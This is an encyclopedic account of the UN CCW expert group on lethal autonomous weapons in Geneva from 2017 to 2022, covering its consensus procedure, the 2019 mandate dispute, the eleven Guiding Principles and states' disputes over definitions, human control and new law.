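# The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva, 2017–2022

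## How the group was set up and how it took decisions

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems is a diplomatic forum in Geneva where states discuss what limits, if any, international law should place on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. It first met in November 2017. It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that limits particular weapons through separate protocols. The states bound by the treaty, called High Contracting Parties, instruct the group and receive its reports. Despite the group's name, its members are government delegations, which negotiate on behalf of their states.

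The group's instructions use the phrase "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), which the parties adopted without defining it. "Autonomous weapon" ordinarily means a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone activates it.

### The treaty and its protocols

States negotiated the CCW under United Nations auspices in 1979 and 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. The main text covers how states join the treaty, amend it and add to it, while the protocols contain the restrictions on weapons. *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), an edition of the treaty by the International Committee of the Red Cross, contains five protocols. Three date from 1980 and cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, and incendiary weapons. The parties added a protocol on blinding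 lasers in 1995 and one on explosive remnants of war in 2003. A state must accept at least two protocols to join and may decline the others.

Many governments came to want a new protocol on autonomous weapons. Under Article 8 of the treaty, any party may propose a protocol, and if a majority of the parties, numbering at least eighteen, agrees, the UN Secretary-General convenes a conference to consider it. Review Conferences, which normally meet every five years, can also consider such proposals. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, and it binds only those that consent.

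Article 8 sets a majority for calling a conference but none for adopting its result; the text on adoption reads only that the conference "may agree". In practice the parties decide by consensus, so a decision passes only if no party objects. A state that dislikes a proposed protocol can therefore keep everyone else from adopting it within the CCW, even though it could decline to join the protocol itself.

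### Three legal terms

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules recur throughout the Geneva talks. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they can expect is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. Precautions in attack are the practicable steps they must take to spare civilians.

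A weapon review is a state's own legal check of a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. No outside body takes part. Practice is uneven enough that in 2016 the CCW parties resolved to urge states that did not yet carry out reviews to do so, and to support them.

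The critical functions are selecting a target and attacking it. The term distinguishes autonomy in these functions, which worries governments, from the autonomy used to steer or land an aircraft. In the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), delegations stressed that a highly autonomous machine may have little or no autonomy in its critical functions, while a semi-autonomous one may have a great deal.

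### From informal meetings to a formal group

In 2013 the annual meeting of CCW parties told its chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on LAWS. Three such meetings followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Their chairs reported under their own responsibility, so the reports bound no government. Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the third meeting, on 11–15 April 2016, for which the parties widened the terms slightly. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the meeting could now agree by consensus on recommendations for the Review Conference that December. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, counted more than three-quarters of the 123 parties in attendance.

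The parties recommended a formal group to "explore and agree on possible recommendations" about options for dealing with the technology, taking into account all proposals, past, present and future. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, their account of 2019 for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that the parties kept this mandate broad on purpose. It was vague because, after three years of talks, governments still disagreed about what the problem was and what to do about it. A commentator for the law forum Just Security observed in 2016 that the four issues an earlier writer had picked out after the 2014 meeting (definitions, human control, accountability and weapon reviews) were still open.

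The Fifth Review Conference, which met in Geneva on 12–16 December 2016 under Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan, accepted the recommendation. Some accounts credit the Sixth, which did not meet until 2021. In Decision 1 of the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the parties established an open-ended group, gave it ten days of meetings in 2017, named Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair and asked it to report to the next annual meeting. Campaigners had wanted more, and Acheson (2016), in *Need more than "slow but steady" when lives are at stake*, welcomed little about the week beyond the decision to begin a formal process.

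### How a year's work ran

The group worked in a yearly cycle. The parties set its mandate and the number of days it would meet. Delegations then debated the agenda items and submitted working papers. Towards the end of the last session, the chair presented a draft report, which delegations reviewed line by line, removing or changing any text that drew a lasting objection. The group adopted the resulting report by consensus and sent it to the annual meeting of parties in November, which decided, also by consensus, whether the group would continue and on what terms.

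Gill opened the group's work in 2017 with a "food-for-thought" paper. According to Acheson's *In pursuit of the unizonk* (2017), Gill tabled his first draft report on the fourth day of the five-day session, and delegations gave their first reactions that afternoon. The group adopted its report the next day, 17 November. The annual meeting opened five days later. In its *Final report* (United Nations, 2017), the meeting welcomed the group's conclusions, granted it ten more days for 2018, kept Gill as chair and put in writing the rule that the group "shall conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus".

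Until 2019 the group could continue meeting only if every party agreed each year to renew its mandate. The group's recommendations did not bind the parties' annual meeting. In August 2018, for example, the group recommended ten days of meetings for 2019, but the parties approved seven.

Gill also introduced material that did not depend on consensus, including panels of outside experts who explained the technology. The April 2018 panel had professors from Hong Kong, Britain, the United States, Belgium and Russia, and the August panel included an officer from the US military academy at West Point and a specialist from the Indian firm Tata Consultancy Services. He also showed delegations a diagram, the "sunrise slide", of the points in a weapon's life where people can exert control: political direction before development, research, testing, deployment and training, use (including the option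 to abort), and assessment afterwards. Some delegations used the idea to argue that no single point of control, such as a human "in the loop", could describe the human role.

The chair, Gill, also wrote a summary under his own responsibility and attached it to the group's report, so it could include views that the agreed text could not. In the 2018 summary, he wrote that delegations generally viewed human control as a core concept for the talks. The conclusions that the group adopted that year use the phrase "human control" only to describe what some states had proposed.

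### Who could attend, speak and block

The group was "open-ended", meaning that every CCW party could take part. Other states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations could attend as observers. The 2018 report lists 84 parties, including China, France, India, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also lists observer states, such as Iran, and several dozen campaign groups and universities.

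Non-governmental organisations had a narrower right to speak. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), an earlier version of the rules the group used, allows them to attend public meetings and submit papers, but they may speak only if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves. In practice they spoke regularly, though only parties could block a decision. Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, for example, both made statements in the opening exchange of April 2018.

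Even observers' participation depends on consensus, because the parties confirm the rules of procedure at the start of a meeting. In November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules only with restrictions on observers, so the parties held that year's annual meeting informally (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

| Year | Chair | Sessions held | Formal days |
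|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Amandeep Singh Gill (India) | 13–17 November | 5 (10 planned) |
| 2018 | Amandeep Singh Gill (India) | 9–13 April; 27–31 August | 10 |
| 2019 | Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski (North Macedonia) | 25–29 March; 20–21 August | 7, plus 3 informal |
| 2020 | Jānis Kārkliņš (Latvia); Gjorgjinski from September | 21–25 September | 5 (10 planned) |
| 2021 | Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve (Belgium) | 3–13 August; 24 September–1 October; 2–8 December | 20 |
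| 2022 | Flávio Soares Damico (Brazil) | 7–11 March; 25–29 July | 10 |

Most of the dates come from Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an online record of the process, and the total for 2021 counts the weekdays between them. The Review Conference had scheduled a first session for April 2017, on condition that the money was in place by 1 March, with August as the fallback. Neither session took place, so the group lost half of its planned meeting time in its first year. The most likely reason is that the CCW was struggling with unpaid contributions at the time.

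Because of the pandemic, the group held only one of its two sessions in 2020. It had planned to meet for five days in June and five in August. France, the United States and most others were willing to meet online or in hybrid form. Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela objected that time differences and poor connections would put some delegations at a disadvantage, and Russia wanted to postpone the sessions until delegates could meet in person. The group settled on two hybrid sessions, in September and November. Russia stayed away from the September session. The November session still appears in Digital Watch's calendar but never took place, according to Bruun's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the Stockholm institute's account of that year. Kārkliņš continued some of the work in writing by inviting comments on the guiding principles that the group had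 agreed in 2019. He received 23 papers and listed the points they had in common. Gjorgjinski replaced him before the September session.

### The mandate dispute of November 2019

The annual meeting of 13–15 November 2019 is the clearest example of how consensus worked under pressure. The parties had to set the group's terms for the two years before the next Review Conference, and they argued over a number and a word.

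States disagreed over how many days the group should meet in 2020 and 2021. Almost all wanted 30 in total. The seven days of 2019 had been too few, and the chair had added three informal days without interpretation, which France in particular thought unfair to delegations that wished to work in their own language. Only Russia opposed the increase. It proposed 20 days, ten a year, and cited the CCW's finances. This argument had some basis after the lost session of 2017, but it also suited a government that saw no need for new rules.

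The chair and many states wanted the group not only to clarify and consider a "normative and operational framework" for these weapons but also to work on its "development", which comes closer to drafting. In the group's report that August, the word "development" was in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. Russia argued that the group had no right to change its own mandate and that the matter belonged to the 2021 Review Conference. But the annual meeting of parties, which had been renewing the mandate since 2017, took the decision in November.

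Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin describe a long struggle that ended with ten days in 2020 and between ten and 20 in 2021, with the exact figure left to the next annual meeting. The word "development" went into the mandate over Russia's objection. The minimum number of days matched the total Russia wanted, and the maximum matched the total everyone else wanted. Russia would have lost a vote on both points. Under consensus, it gave way on the word but got a compromise on the days, and it could still contest the remaining ten a year later.

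### The argument over the veto

Critics conclude that the consensus rule gives every state a veto. Ray Acheson of Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that has reported on the CCW meetings for years, put this most sharply, writing after the 2022 annual meeting that the convention is "turning into a one-state forum" in which Russia alone overrides the great majority (*Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, 2022). Critics also object that a delegation can use up days the group needs for substance by withholding consent from an agenda or a calendar, without having to defend a position on autonomous weapons.

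Defenders of the CCW reply that it keeps the main military powers in the talks. Its drafters stressed in the preamble that all states should join, "especially the militarily significant States". A treaty could be negotiated elsewhere without consensus, as the 2008 ban on cluster munitions was in the Oslo process, but this needs a government willing to lead and pay for it. At the end of 2019 Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin could not identify one, and none of the technologically advanced military powers that wanted progress in the CCW had shown clear interest in leaving it. Without those powers, new rules would mostly bind states that were not building the weapons.

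The consensus rule may help keep powerful states in the talks, but their attendance is weak evidence that they will accept limits, because a state risks little by attending when it can block any result it dislikes. The rule did not always secure attendance either, as Russia was absent in September 2020. The parties have still managed to add protocols by consensus, on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war, when no party was determined enough to stop the others.

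## The eleven Guiding Principles of 2019

The group's best-known product is a list of eleven Guiding Principles, about a page long, which the CCW parties endorsed in November 2019. Governments that wanted a treaty and those that opposed one both agreed to the list, but they have since disagreed about what it commits them to.

### From ten principles to eleven

Under Gill, the group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles" in August 2018. Gjorgjinski tried to build on them in 2019, as he describes in his summary of the year, an addendum to the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). Before an informal meeting in May, he circulated a draft that arranged the year's conclusions as sub-points under the ten principles. His draft for a June meeting proposed turning some of those conclusions into new principles. Delegations eventually agreed to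 add one principle.

Acheson (2019) writes in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* that the last day of the August session ran until 03:08 the next morning. The group dropped the word "possible" and added a principle on human–machine interaction. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin attribute the addition to delegations' growing interest in human control, although the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom kept the phrase "human control" out of it. In November the parties endorsed all eleven principles "after considerable debate", LeGrone reports in *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW* (*Arms Control Today*). At the same meeting, they could not agree to start work on a legal instrument.

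The group inserted the new principle as (c), which moved every later principle down one letter. The principle on accountability, for example, was (c) in 2018 and became (d) in 2019. The wording of the original ten did not change.

| Subject | 2019 | 2018 | The principle in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | (a) | (a) | IHL applies fully to all weapons, including any LAWS. |
| Existing law | (e) | (d) | States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances, in line with their existing obligations. |
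| Human responsibility | (b) | (b) | Humans must remain responsible for decisions on using weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. |
| Human responsibility | (c) | – | Human–machine interaction should ensure that any use of these weapons is lawful. Its quality and extent depend on the situation and the weapon. |
| Human responsibility | (d) | (c) | States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including through a responsible chain of human command and control. |
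| Safeguards | (f) | (e) | States that develop or acquire these weapons should consider physical and cyber security, and the risks of proliferation and of terrorists obtaining them. |
| Safeguards | (g) | (f) | Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying new technology in any weapon. |
| Possible benefits | (h) | (g) | States should consider using the technology to help uphold IHL and other legal obligations. |
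| Framing | (i) | (h) | Policy measures should not treat the technology as if it were human. |
| Limits on regulation | (j) | (i) | CCW discussions and measures should not hamper progress in peaceful uses of "intelligent autonomous technologies", or access to them. |
| Forum | (k) | (j) | The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue and seeks to balance military necessity with humanitarian considerations. |

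### What each principle leaves undecided

Richard Moyes examined the list paragraph by paragraph in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019). Article 36 is a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article on weapon reviews. The United States went through the same list in its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020). The two documents agree on some points despite starting from opposed positions.

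Moyes points out that no state had argued that IHL did not apply to these weapons, so states conceded nothing by accepting principle (a). The principle leaves open whether IHL is sufficient, which is what governments dispute. It also omits human rights law, which matters when police or soldiers use weapons outside armed conflict.

Principle (e) repeats the duty to review new weapons, but only "in accordance with States' obligations". This qualification matters for the United States, which has not joined Additional Protocol I. The United States conducts reviews as good practice but denies that the protocol's article on them reflects customary law, which would also bind states outside the protocol. The principle sets no common test for reviews and does not require states to publish the results.

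Under principles (b) and (d), a commander cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the machine. Neither principle specifies how responsibility is divided among the people who design, buy, authorise and operate a weapon. Moyes worries that a commander could be formally accountable for an attack but not reasonably responsible for its outcome, because the armed forces authorised the weapon to act with too much freedom. The United States proposed that each person be responsible for their own decisions, and said that accidental harm to civilians from a malfunction is not in itself a violation of IHL. On that reading, a state could follow both principles and still find that nobody had broken the law when a weapon killed civilians by mistake.

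The safeguards in principle (f) could apply to almost any weapon, and a state meets the principle by considering them. Principle (g) is just as general and sets no level of risk at which a state would have to stop, but Moyes thinks it is the only one that might lead to something new. It commits states to assess risk without tying the assessment to a particular treaty, so they could look at the cumulative harm from a weapon as well as the harm from individual attacks.

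Principle (h) came mainly from the United States, which wants states to consider how autonomy could protect civilians. Its examples include munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, better awareness of where civilians are, and automated targeting that improves precision. Moyes accepts that some new weapons may carry less risk for civilians than existing ones. He objects to the claim that they help people comply with the law, since a commander can always comply by calling off an attack. His objection to the wording is sound, but it does not affect much of the American case, because the United States also argues that the technology could reduce civilian deaths that occur even when everyone obeys the law.

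Both documents support principle (i). Legal duties fall on people and states, so, as the United States puts it, a "smart" weapon can no more violate IHL than a "dumb" one. Moyes makes the same point to his fellow campaigners, some of whom argue that a robot could not apply the rule of proportionality. He points out that humans have to apply it.

Moyes and the United States also differ over principle (j). Moyes finds it implausible that states would ban sensors and computers by accident, and notes that the ban on blinding lasers did not hold back civilian technology. He takes more seriously the fear that export restrictions could limit some countries' access to technology with both civilian and military uses. The United States reads the principle more broadly than its wording, which covers only "peaceful uses", and wants defensive uses left unhindered as well.

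Principle (k) calls the CCW "an appropriate framework", and the indefinite article leaves states free to negotiate elsewhere.

### Human–machine interaction in principle (c)

Principle (c) comes closest to the central dispute over how much people must do when a weapon selects and attacks targets. Under this principle, human–machine interaction should ensure lawful use. The interaction can take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, an idea that delegations had discussed using Gill's "sunrise slide". To decide how much interaction a weapon needs, states should consider "a range of factors", including the operational context and the characteristics and capabilities of the weapon as a whole.

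The principle sets no minimum level of human involvement. It does not require a person to approve each target or to be able to stop an attack, and it does not limit how long or over what area a weapon may operate. It also does not specify how any of the factors should affect human involvement, for example whether the presence of civilians calls for closer supervision.

Suppose two armies buy a weapon that patrols an area and fires at vehicles matching a stored profile. One army requires an operator to approve every shot. The other tests the weapon, trains the crew and lets it fire unattended for a day. Both could describe their practice as human-machine interaction that ensures lawful use. If they disagreed about whether the unattended weapon was lawful, they would have to argue the question under IHL, because principle (c) supplies no further test.

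The American commentary shows how much this leaves open. In it, the United States proposed to implement principle (c) through engineering and testing, operator training, and clear controls for switching functions on and off. It also argued that a weapon may lawfully attack targets that its operator did not specifically intend to strike when activating it. It gave the example of a defensive system that intercepts incoming projectiles, where human approval of each shot could come too late.

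Moyes thinks the mention of "operational context" implies that some of the interaction must happen when people know the circumstances of use. But he concedes that a state could define the context as loosely as "at sea". He calls the principle a useful addition, though only a "placeholder" for work that states had yet to do.

Principle (c) also makes legality the only measure of whether the human role is adequate. The paragraph introducing the principles mentions "relevant ethical perspectives", but only as a guide for the group's continued work. The text offers little support to a government that objects on moral grounds to machines killing people, even when the killing is lawful.

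### Legal status

The principles are a political commitment that the parties endorsed by consensus at an annual meeting. No state signed or ratified them. Most of the principles use "should". "Must" appears only in (b), (d) and (e), and (d) and (e) refer to international law that applies anyway. A state that ignored the advice on cyber security in (f) would not break any rule created by the principles.

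In the introductory paragraph, the group affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". A government could therefore accept that humans must remain responsible and still oppose a treaty, or accept the CCW as an appropriate forum and later support talks elsewhere.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 8*, the parties nevertheless decided that the group would use the principles, along with its earlier conclusions and further legal, technical and military work, "as a basis for its consensus recommendations" on a normative and operational framework. The group had also agreed in August that it "may further develop and elaborate" the principles.

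### A declaration, a starting point or a substitute

France and Germany wanted to give the principles more political weight. On 26 September 2019, seven weeks before the CCW parties endorsed the list, foreign ministers from the two countries and dozens of others backed a declaration on LAWS at the United Nations in New York, through the Franco-German-led Alliance for Multilateralism. The declaration, which had the eleven principles attached, encouraged states to promote them worldwide and to work on their "further elaboration and expansion". It also called for the "development" of a framework, a word that Russia would resist in November.

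Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Ban Treaty Only Credible Solution* (2019) welcomed the ministers' attention but called the declaration unambitious and ambiguous. Some countries in the CCW talks understood a "normative framework" as guidelines that would leave the law unchanged, while others meant a new treaty. Moyes wrote that France and Germany had earlier undertaken to work for a political declaration, and that by calling the principles a declaration they could argue that they had delivered one without changing the content.

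The 2018 report gives some support to his complaint. It says delegations discussed a proposal for a political declaration that would have affirmed that human control over the use of force is necessary and included elements of transparency and technology review. The eleven principles, adopted a year later, require weapon reviews and human accountability, but they contain no general requirement of human control over the use of force and no commitment to transparency.

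The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) responded more warmly. In its statement to the November meeting, *States must address concerns raised by autonomous weapons* (2019), it welcomed the new principle on human–machine interaction as a complement to the other ten. It also told governments that existing IHL does not provide all the answers, and that they needed to limit both the types of autonomous weapons and the situations in which armed forces use them.

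Some supporters of a binding instrument argued that the principles themselves required progress towards negotiating one. A large majority took this view at a meeting documented by the German political foundation FES, based on a good-faith reading of (b), (c) and (d). All the participants wanted LAWS stigmatised, so their agreement is little evidence of opinion in the CCW. The "without prejudice" clause also makes their reading hard to defend. The clause equally counts against treating the principles as a finished result, because it refers to further discussions.

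### The national commentaries of 2020

In June 2019 campaigners asked the group, "What does it mean to 'operationalize' guiding principles?" (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2019). Kārkliņš put much the same question to governments in 2020, when he called for comments on how they would apply the principles at national level. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists replies from China, Russia and the United States, among others, and a joint paper by nine countries including Austria, Brazil, Germany and Mexico. The campaigners sent an outline of a treaty instead of national measures (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2020).

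The commentaries were more concrete than the principles. In *'Autonomous' weapons*, an analysis for the campaign group Article 36, Minor (2020) found that at least fourteen mentioned limits on the time or area in which a weapon operates. At least fourteen mentioned technical measures such as supervision, recall or self-destruction, and more than ten discussed whether users could predict a weapon's effects. Switzerland suggested restricting the kinds of target a weapon may recognise according to its surroundings. These counts show which ideas governments were considering, but Minor warns against taking a mention as support for her proposals.

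Kārkliņš drew six common points from the papers, which Bruun summarises:

- IHL applies to LAWS and regulates their use.
- The principles apply throughout a weapon's life.
- States need to do more work on the type and extent of human involvement or control that the law requires.
- States need national measures to ensure that they can use LAWS lawfully.
- Weapon reviews must pay particular attention to the unique characteristics of the technology.
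- The CCW remains the appropriate framework.

Much of this restates the principles. The points on national measures and weapon reviews go slightly further, but they leave each government to decide what to do. States also disagreed in their papers about the status of the principles. Finland and France considered them ready for states to apply at home, while the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, wanted further work on them.

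In its opening statement to the group's September meeting, the American delegation thanked Kārkliņš for a "substantial body of work" (*Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, 2020). Two days later, in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Commonalities, CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2020), Bonnie Docherty estimated that at least three-quarters of states had treated human control as central, and urged them to negotiate a treaty on that basis. The chair's paper supported the more modest conclusion that governments agreed they still had to work out how much human involvement or control the law requires, which principle (c) had left open.

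## The disputes over definitions, human control and new law

Governments had to say which weapons they meant before they could agree how much human involvement the law requires. They also disagreed about whether existing law was enough. The United States, Russia and China set out their positions mainly in their own working papers, and Austria mostly in joint proposals with like-minded states.

### Which weapons?

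In the 2018 United Nations report, the group described autonomy as a spectrum and doubted that technical criteria alone could set a threshold. In 2019, states generally agreed to focus on the critical functions. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that India suggested treating self-learning, or the ability to redefine a mission, as a key characteristic, but Costa Rica and Peru thought this too restrictive.

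The United States saw no need for a definition. Its *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) argued that a legal definition normally sets the scope of a particular rule, and the parties had not decided to write such a rule. If delegations tried to define what to ban, the paper said, they would spend their time negotiating what the ban covered before they understood the problem. The United States also did not want to measure how intelligent a weapon is, reasoning that the law of war regulates how people use a rocket, regardless of whether it burns solid or liquid fuel.

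The Pentagon has a definition of "autonomous weapon" for its own purposes. It matches the ordinary meaning of the term and includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

Russia wanted a definition first, one that excluded all weapons already in service. The American news site Defense One (2017) quoted a Russian paper that called the lack of working samples "the main problem" in the discussion. Russia (2018) argued that a definition based on identifying targets and ordering strikes would cover highly automated weapons that, in its view, already operate selectively and lawfully. It said such a definition would also imply that states wanted to take these functions back from machines, even where machines perform them better.

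At the late-night session in August 2019, the Russian delegation frustrated others by repeatedly insisting that autonomy was not a key characteristic of LAWS. This claim follows from the earlier paper. If many existing weapons are highly autonomous and none is a LAWS, something else must set LAWS apart. Russia pointed to "advanced" artificial intelligence but did not define the term. Its complaint about the lack of samples is weaker, because the CCW parties banned blinding lasers in 1995 without waiting for armies to use them widely.

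Delegations also disputed the word "lethal". Bruun, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, lists India, Israel and Russia among the few that insisted on it in 2021. The majority, including Austria, wanted a wider scope because a weapon can violate IHL without killing anyone, for example by injuring civilians or destroying their homes. Austria also needed a technical definition less than Russia did, because the treaty Austria wanted would require human control over a weapon's critical functions, however sophisticated the weapon.

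China offered the narrowest definition. The law and security site Lawfare quotes the five characteristics in its 2018 position paper:

- **Lethality.** The 2022 version specifies a sufficient lethal payload.
- **Autonomy**, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task.
- **Impossibility of termination**, so that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate effect**, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
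- **Evolution**, meaning that it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) kept the list almost unchanged but used it to describe "unacceptable" weapons, which it said states should prohibit. "Acceptable" weapons could be highly autonomous if they stayed under human control, if people could suspend them at any time and if they complied with IHL. China argued that autonomy at some points in the "killing chain" need not cause indiscriminate harm. A reconnaissance drone, for example, may be very autonomous without raising humanitarian concerns. China also argued that a general prohibition could deprive countries of legitimate defences.

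### An illustration: two weapons under five tests

Suppose two weapons are already in service. One is a ship's close-in defence gun. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it detects incoming missiles by radar and fires at them until the crew switches it off. The other is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead. It circles an area for an hour, compares vehicles with a stored profile of a tank, and dives onto the first match. This model has no radio link, so nobody can recall it.

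| Test | Defence gun | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon definition (United States) | Inside, despite the supervision | Inside |
| Future systems only (Russia) | Outside, because it already exists | Outside for the same reason; the defence ministry's own definition also excludes munitions |
| All five "unacceptable" characteristics (China) | Outside: the crew can stop it and it attacks only missiles | Outside: nobody can stop it, but it attacks only matching vehicles and does not learn |
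| "Acceptable" category (China) | Inside, if the crew uses it lawfully | Outside, because nobody can suspend it |
| Critical functions (Austria, Brazil and Chile) | Inside, and would need meaningful human control | Inside, and would need meaningful human control |

A ban that used the Russian or Chinese definition would cover neither weapon. The loitering munition also falls between China's two categories, and the 2022 paper has no rule for it. The Pentagon definition is broader, which is a drawback for anyone drafting a ban because it covers a type of gun that navies have relied on for decades. Delegations discussed in 2018 whether such guns came under the group's mandate but did not settle the matter.

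### What role must people keep?

Many delegations hoped to avoid these problems by starting from the human role instead of the machine. Gill's "sunrise slide", which showed the stages in a weapon's life, gave them a way to do so.

People exercise a different kind of control at each stage. Engineers can build in a means of intervening, and testers can check whether forces can use the weapon lawfully. Commanders decide when and where to use force. Operators monitor the weapon and, if its design allows, abort the attack. Investigators can examine its records afterwards. Gill also indicated on the slide that national rules could cover every stage, but international regulation might reach only some.

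This approach can accommodate a weapon whose munitions nobody can stop after release, such as the anti-tank artillery weapon a presenter described at the 2018 talks. Its users choose only the target area. Each warhead releases two munitions, which search an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, attack a target if they find one and otherwise destroy themselves. The weapon had been in service for fifteen years, and two states had approved it in legal reviews. Its defenders could point to human control in design, testing and the choice of area, but anyone who thinks control must include the power to intervene would find none at the moment of attack.

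Most states used the term "human control", often "meaningful human control", but they disagreed about what it involved. The *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) records calls for direct control in both design and use, and for limits on how long and how far a weapon may operate. Several delegations thought control depended on being able to intervene after activation. Others replied that every weapon reaches a point where nobody can intervene. Austria, Brazil and Mexico argued that ethics requires direct human agency in decisions to use force, whatever the law permits.

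The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase from a 2012 Pentagon directive. Its paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) argued that an operator can have control while exercising little judgement, for example by reflexively pressing a button to approve every strike the system recommends. Automation can also serve human intentions better by taking control away, as when an American aircraft system takes over from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. The United States rejected a fixed standard because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation.

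The button example is a good objection to crude measures of control, but supporters of *meaningful* human control would also call that operator's role inadequate. The two sides differ more over whether there should be a minimum. The "appropriate" standard has no minimum, and each government decides what is appropriate. Australia also disliked the term "control" as a standard for individual weapons. It instead described a "system of control", meaning all the national processes through which people direct military capabilities, from design and training to use. This describes more fully how armed forces work, but a state with such a system could still let a particular weapon attack unsupervised for a day.

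Russia accepted that people must maintain control over the machine, but doubted that anyone could devise criteria for how "significant" the control had to be. It wanted to leave the forms and methods of control to states. Under China's 2022 paper, people must be able to suspend a weapon at any time for it to be acceptable, which is a stricter test than the American one. But China would also let each country choose its own measures for meeting that test.

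### How "human control" left the 2019 report

Earlier reports had used "human control", but in August 2019 the group removed it as a stand-alone phrase. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin attribute this to the insistence of the American delegation. Acheson also names France, Russia and the United Kingdom as vocal opponents. She writes that the phrase was removed from the draft early, and that Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried and failed to restore it.

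The two accounts are compatible, because one delegation can insist on a deletion that others support. But those others differed more than Acheson's grouping suggests. The United Kingdom had submitted a paper on its "perspective on human control" the year before, and Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin place the country among the states that offered alternative terms as a compromise. Acheson herself quotes the French armed forces minister as saying earlier in 2019 that France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine beyond human control. A government may support human control as its own policy and still keep the phrase out of an agreed text, where others could later treat it as a legal standard.

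Acheson attributes the opposition to these countries' investment in autonomous weapons. That motive is plausible, but it does not answer the American objection that states meant different things by the term. The final report used "human–machine interaction" as the general phrase and allowed that it could include "elements of control and judgement". The American delegation said in the early hours that it would discuss human control in future, but in 2021 it again opposed the term, along with Canada, Israel and others.

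### Is new law needed?

In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the group negotiate "a legally-binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions". Austria argued that national weapon reviews do not produce a common international standard. Brazil feared that the weapons would weaken accountability, because people would not answer for choices they had not made.

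The United States replied that existing IHL provides a comprehensive framework and that new standards could soon be obsolete, because a weapon that would be indiscriminate if built today might, with later technology, endanger fewer civilians than the alternatives. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a US paper, cited benefits of autonomy besides greater precision. For example, guns that shoot down incoming shells give commanders time to plan a precise response instead of firing back at once. A later American paper added automatic logs for investigators and weapons that record where their ammunition failed to explode.

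These examples show that autonomy can improve compliance, but they include no figures on civilian deaths. Better aim also does not help if the weapon has misidentified its target. Gautam Shroff of Tata Consultancy Services told the group in August 2018 that otherwise accurate deep-learning systems make glaring errors with great confidence. A treaty could also accommodate the American argument by allowing precise defensive weapons and restricting others. The United States later promoted a non-binding code of conduct instead.

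Russia likewise held that existing law was sufficient. Its best argument was that an autonomous weapon does nothing unless someone programs it and orders its use, and that the law already requires the officer who gives the order to first assess the danger to civilians and take all possible steps to avoid losses. On this view, a new treaty would add little to that duty and might restrict weapons that help officers fulfil it.

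China appeared to side with Austria on 13 April 2018, when its delegation expressed a desire to negotiate a CCW protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) added both countries to its list of states calling for a ban, which grew that week from 22 to 26. But China's proposal covered only the use of the weapons and would have let states develop and produce them, according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), an analysis from the American think tank CNAS. Also on 13 April, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

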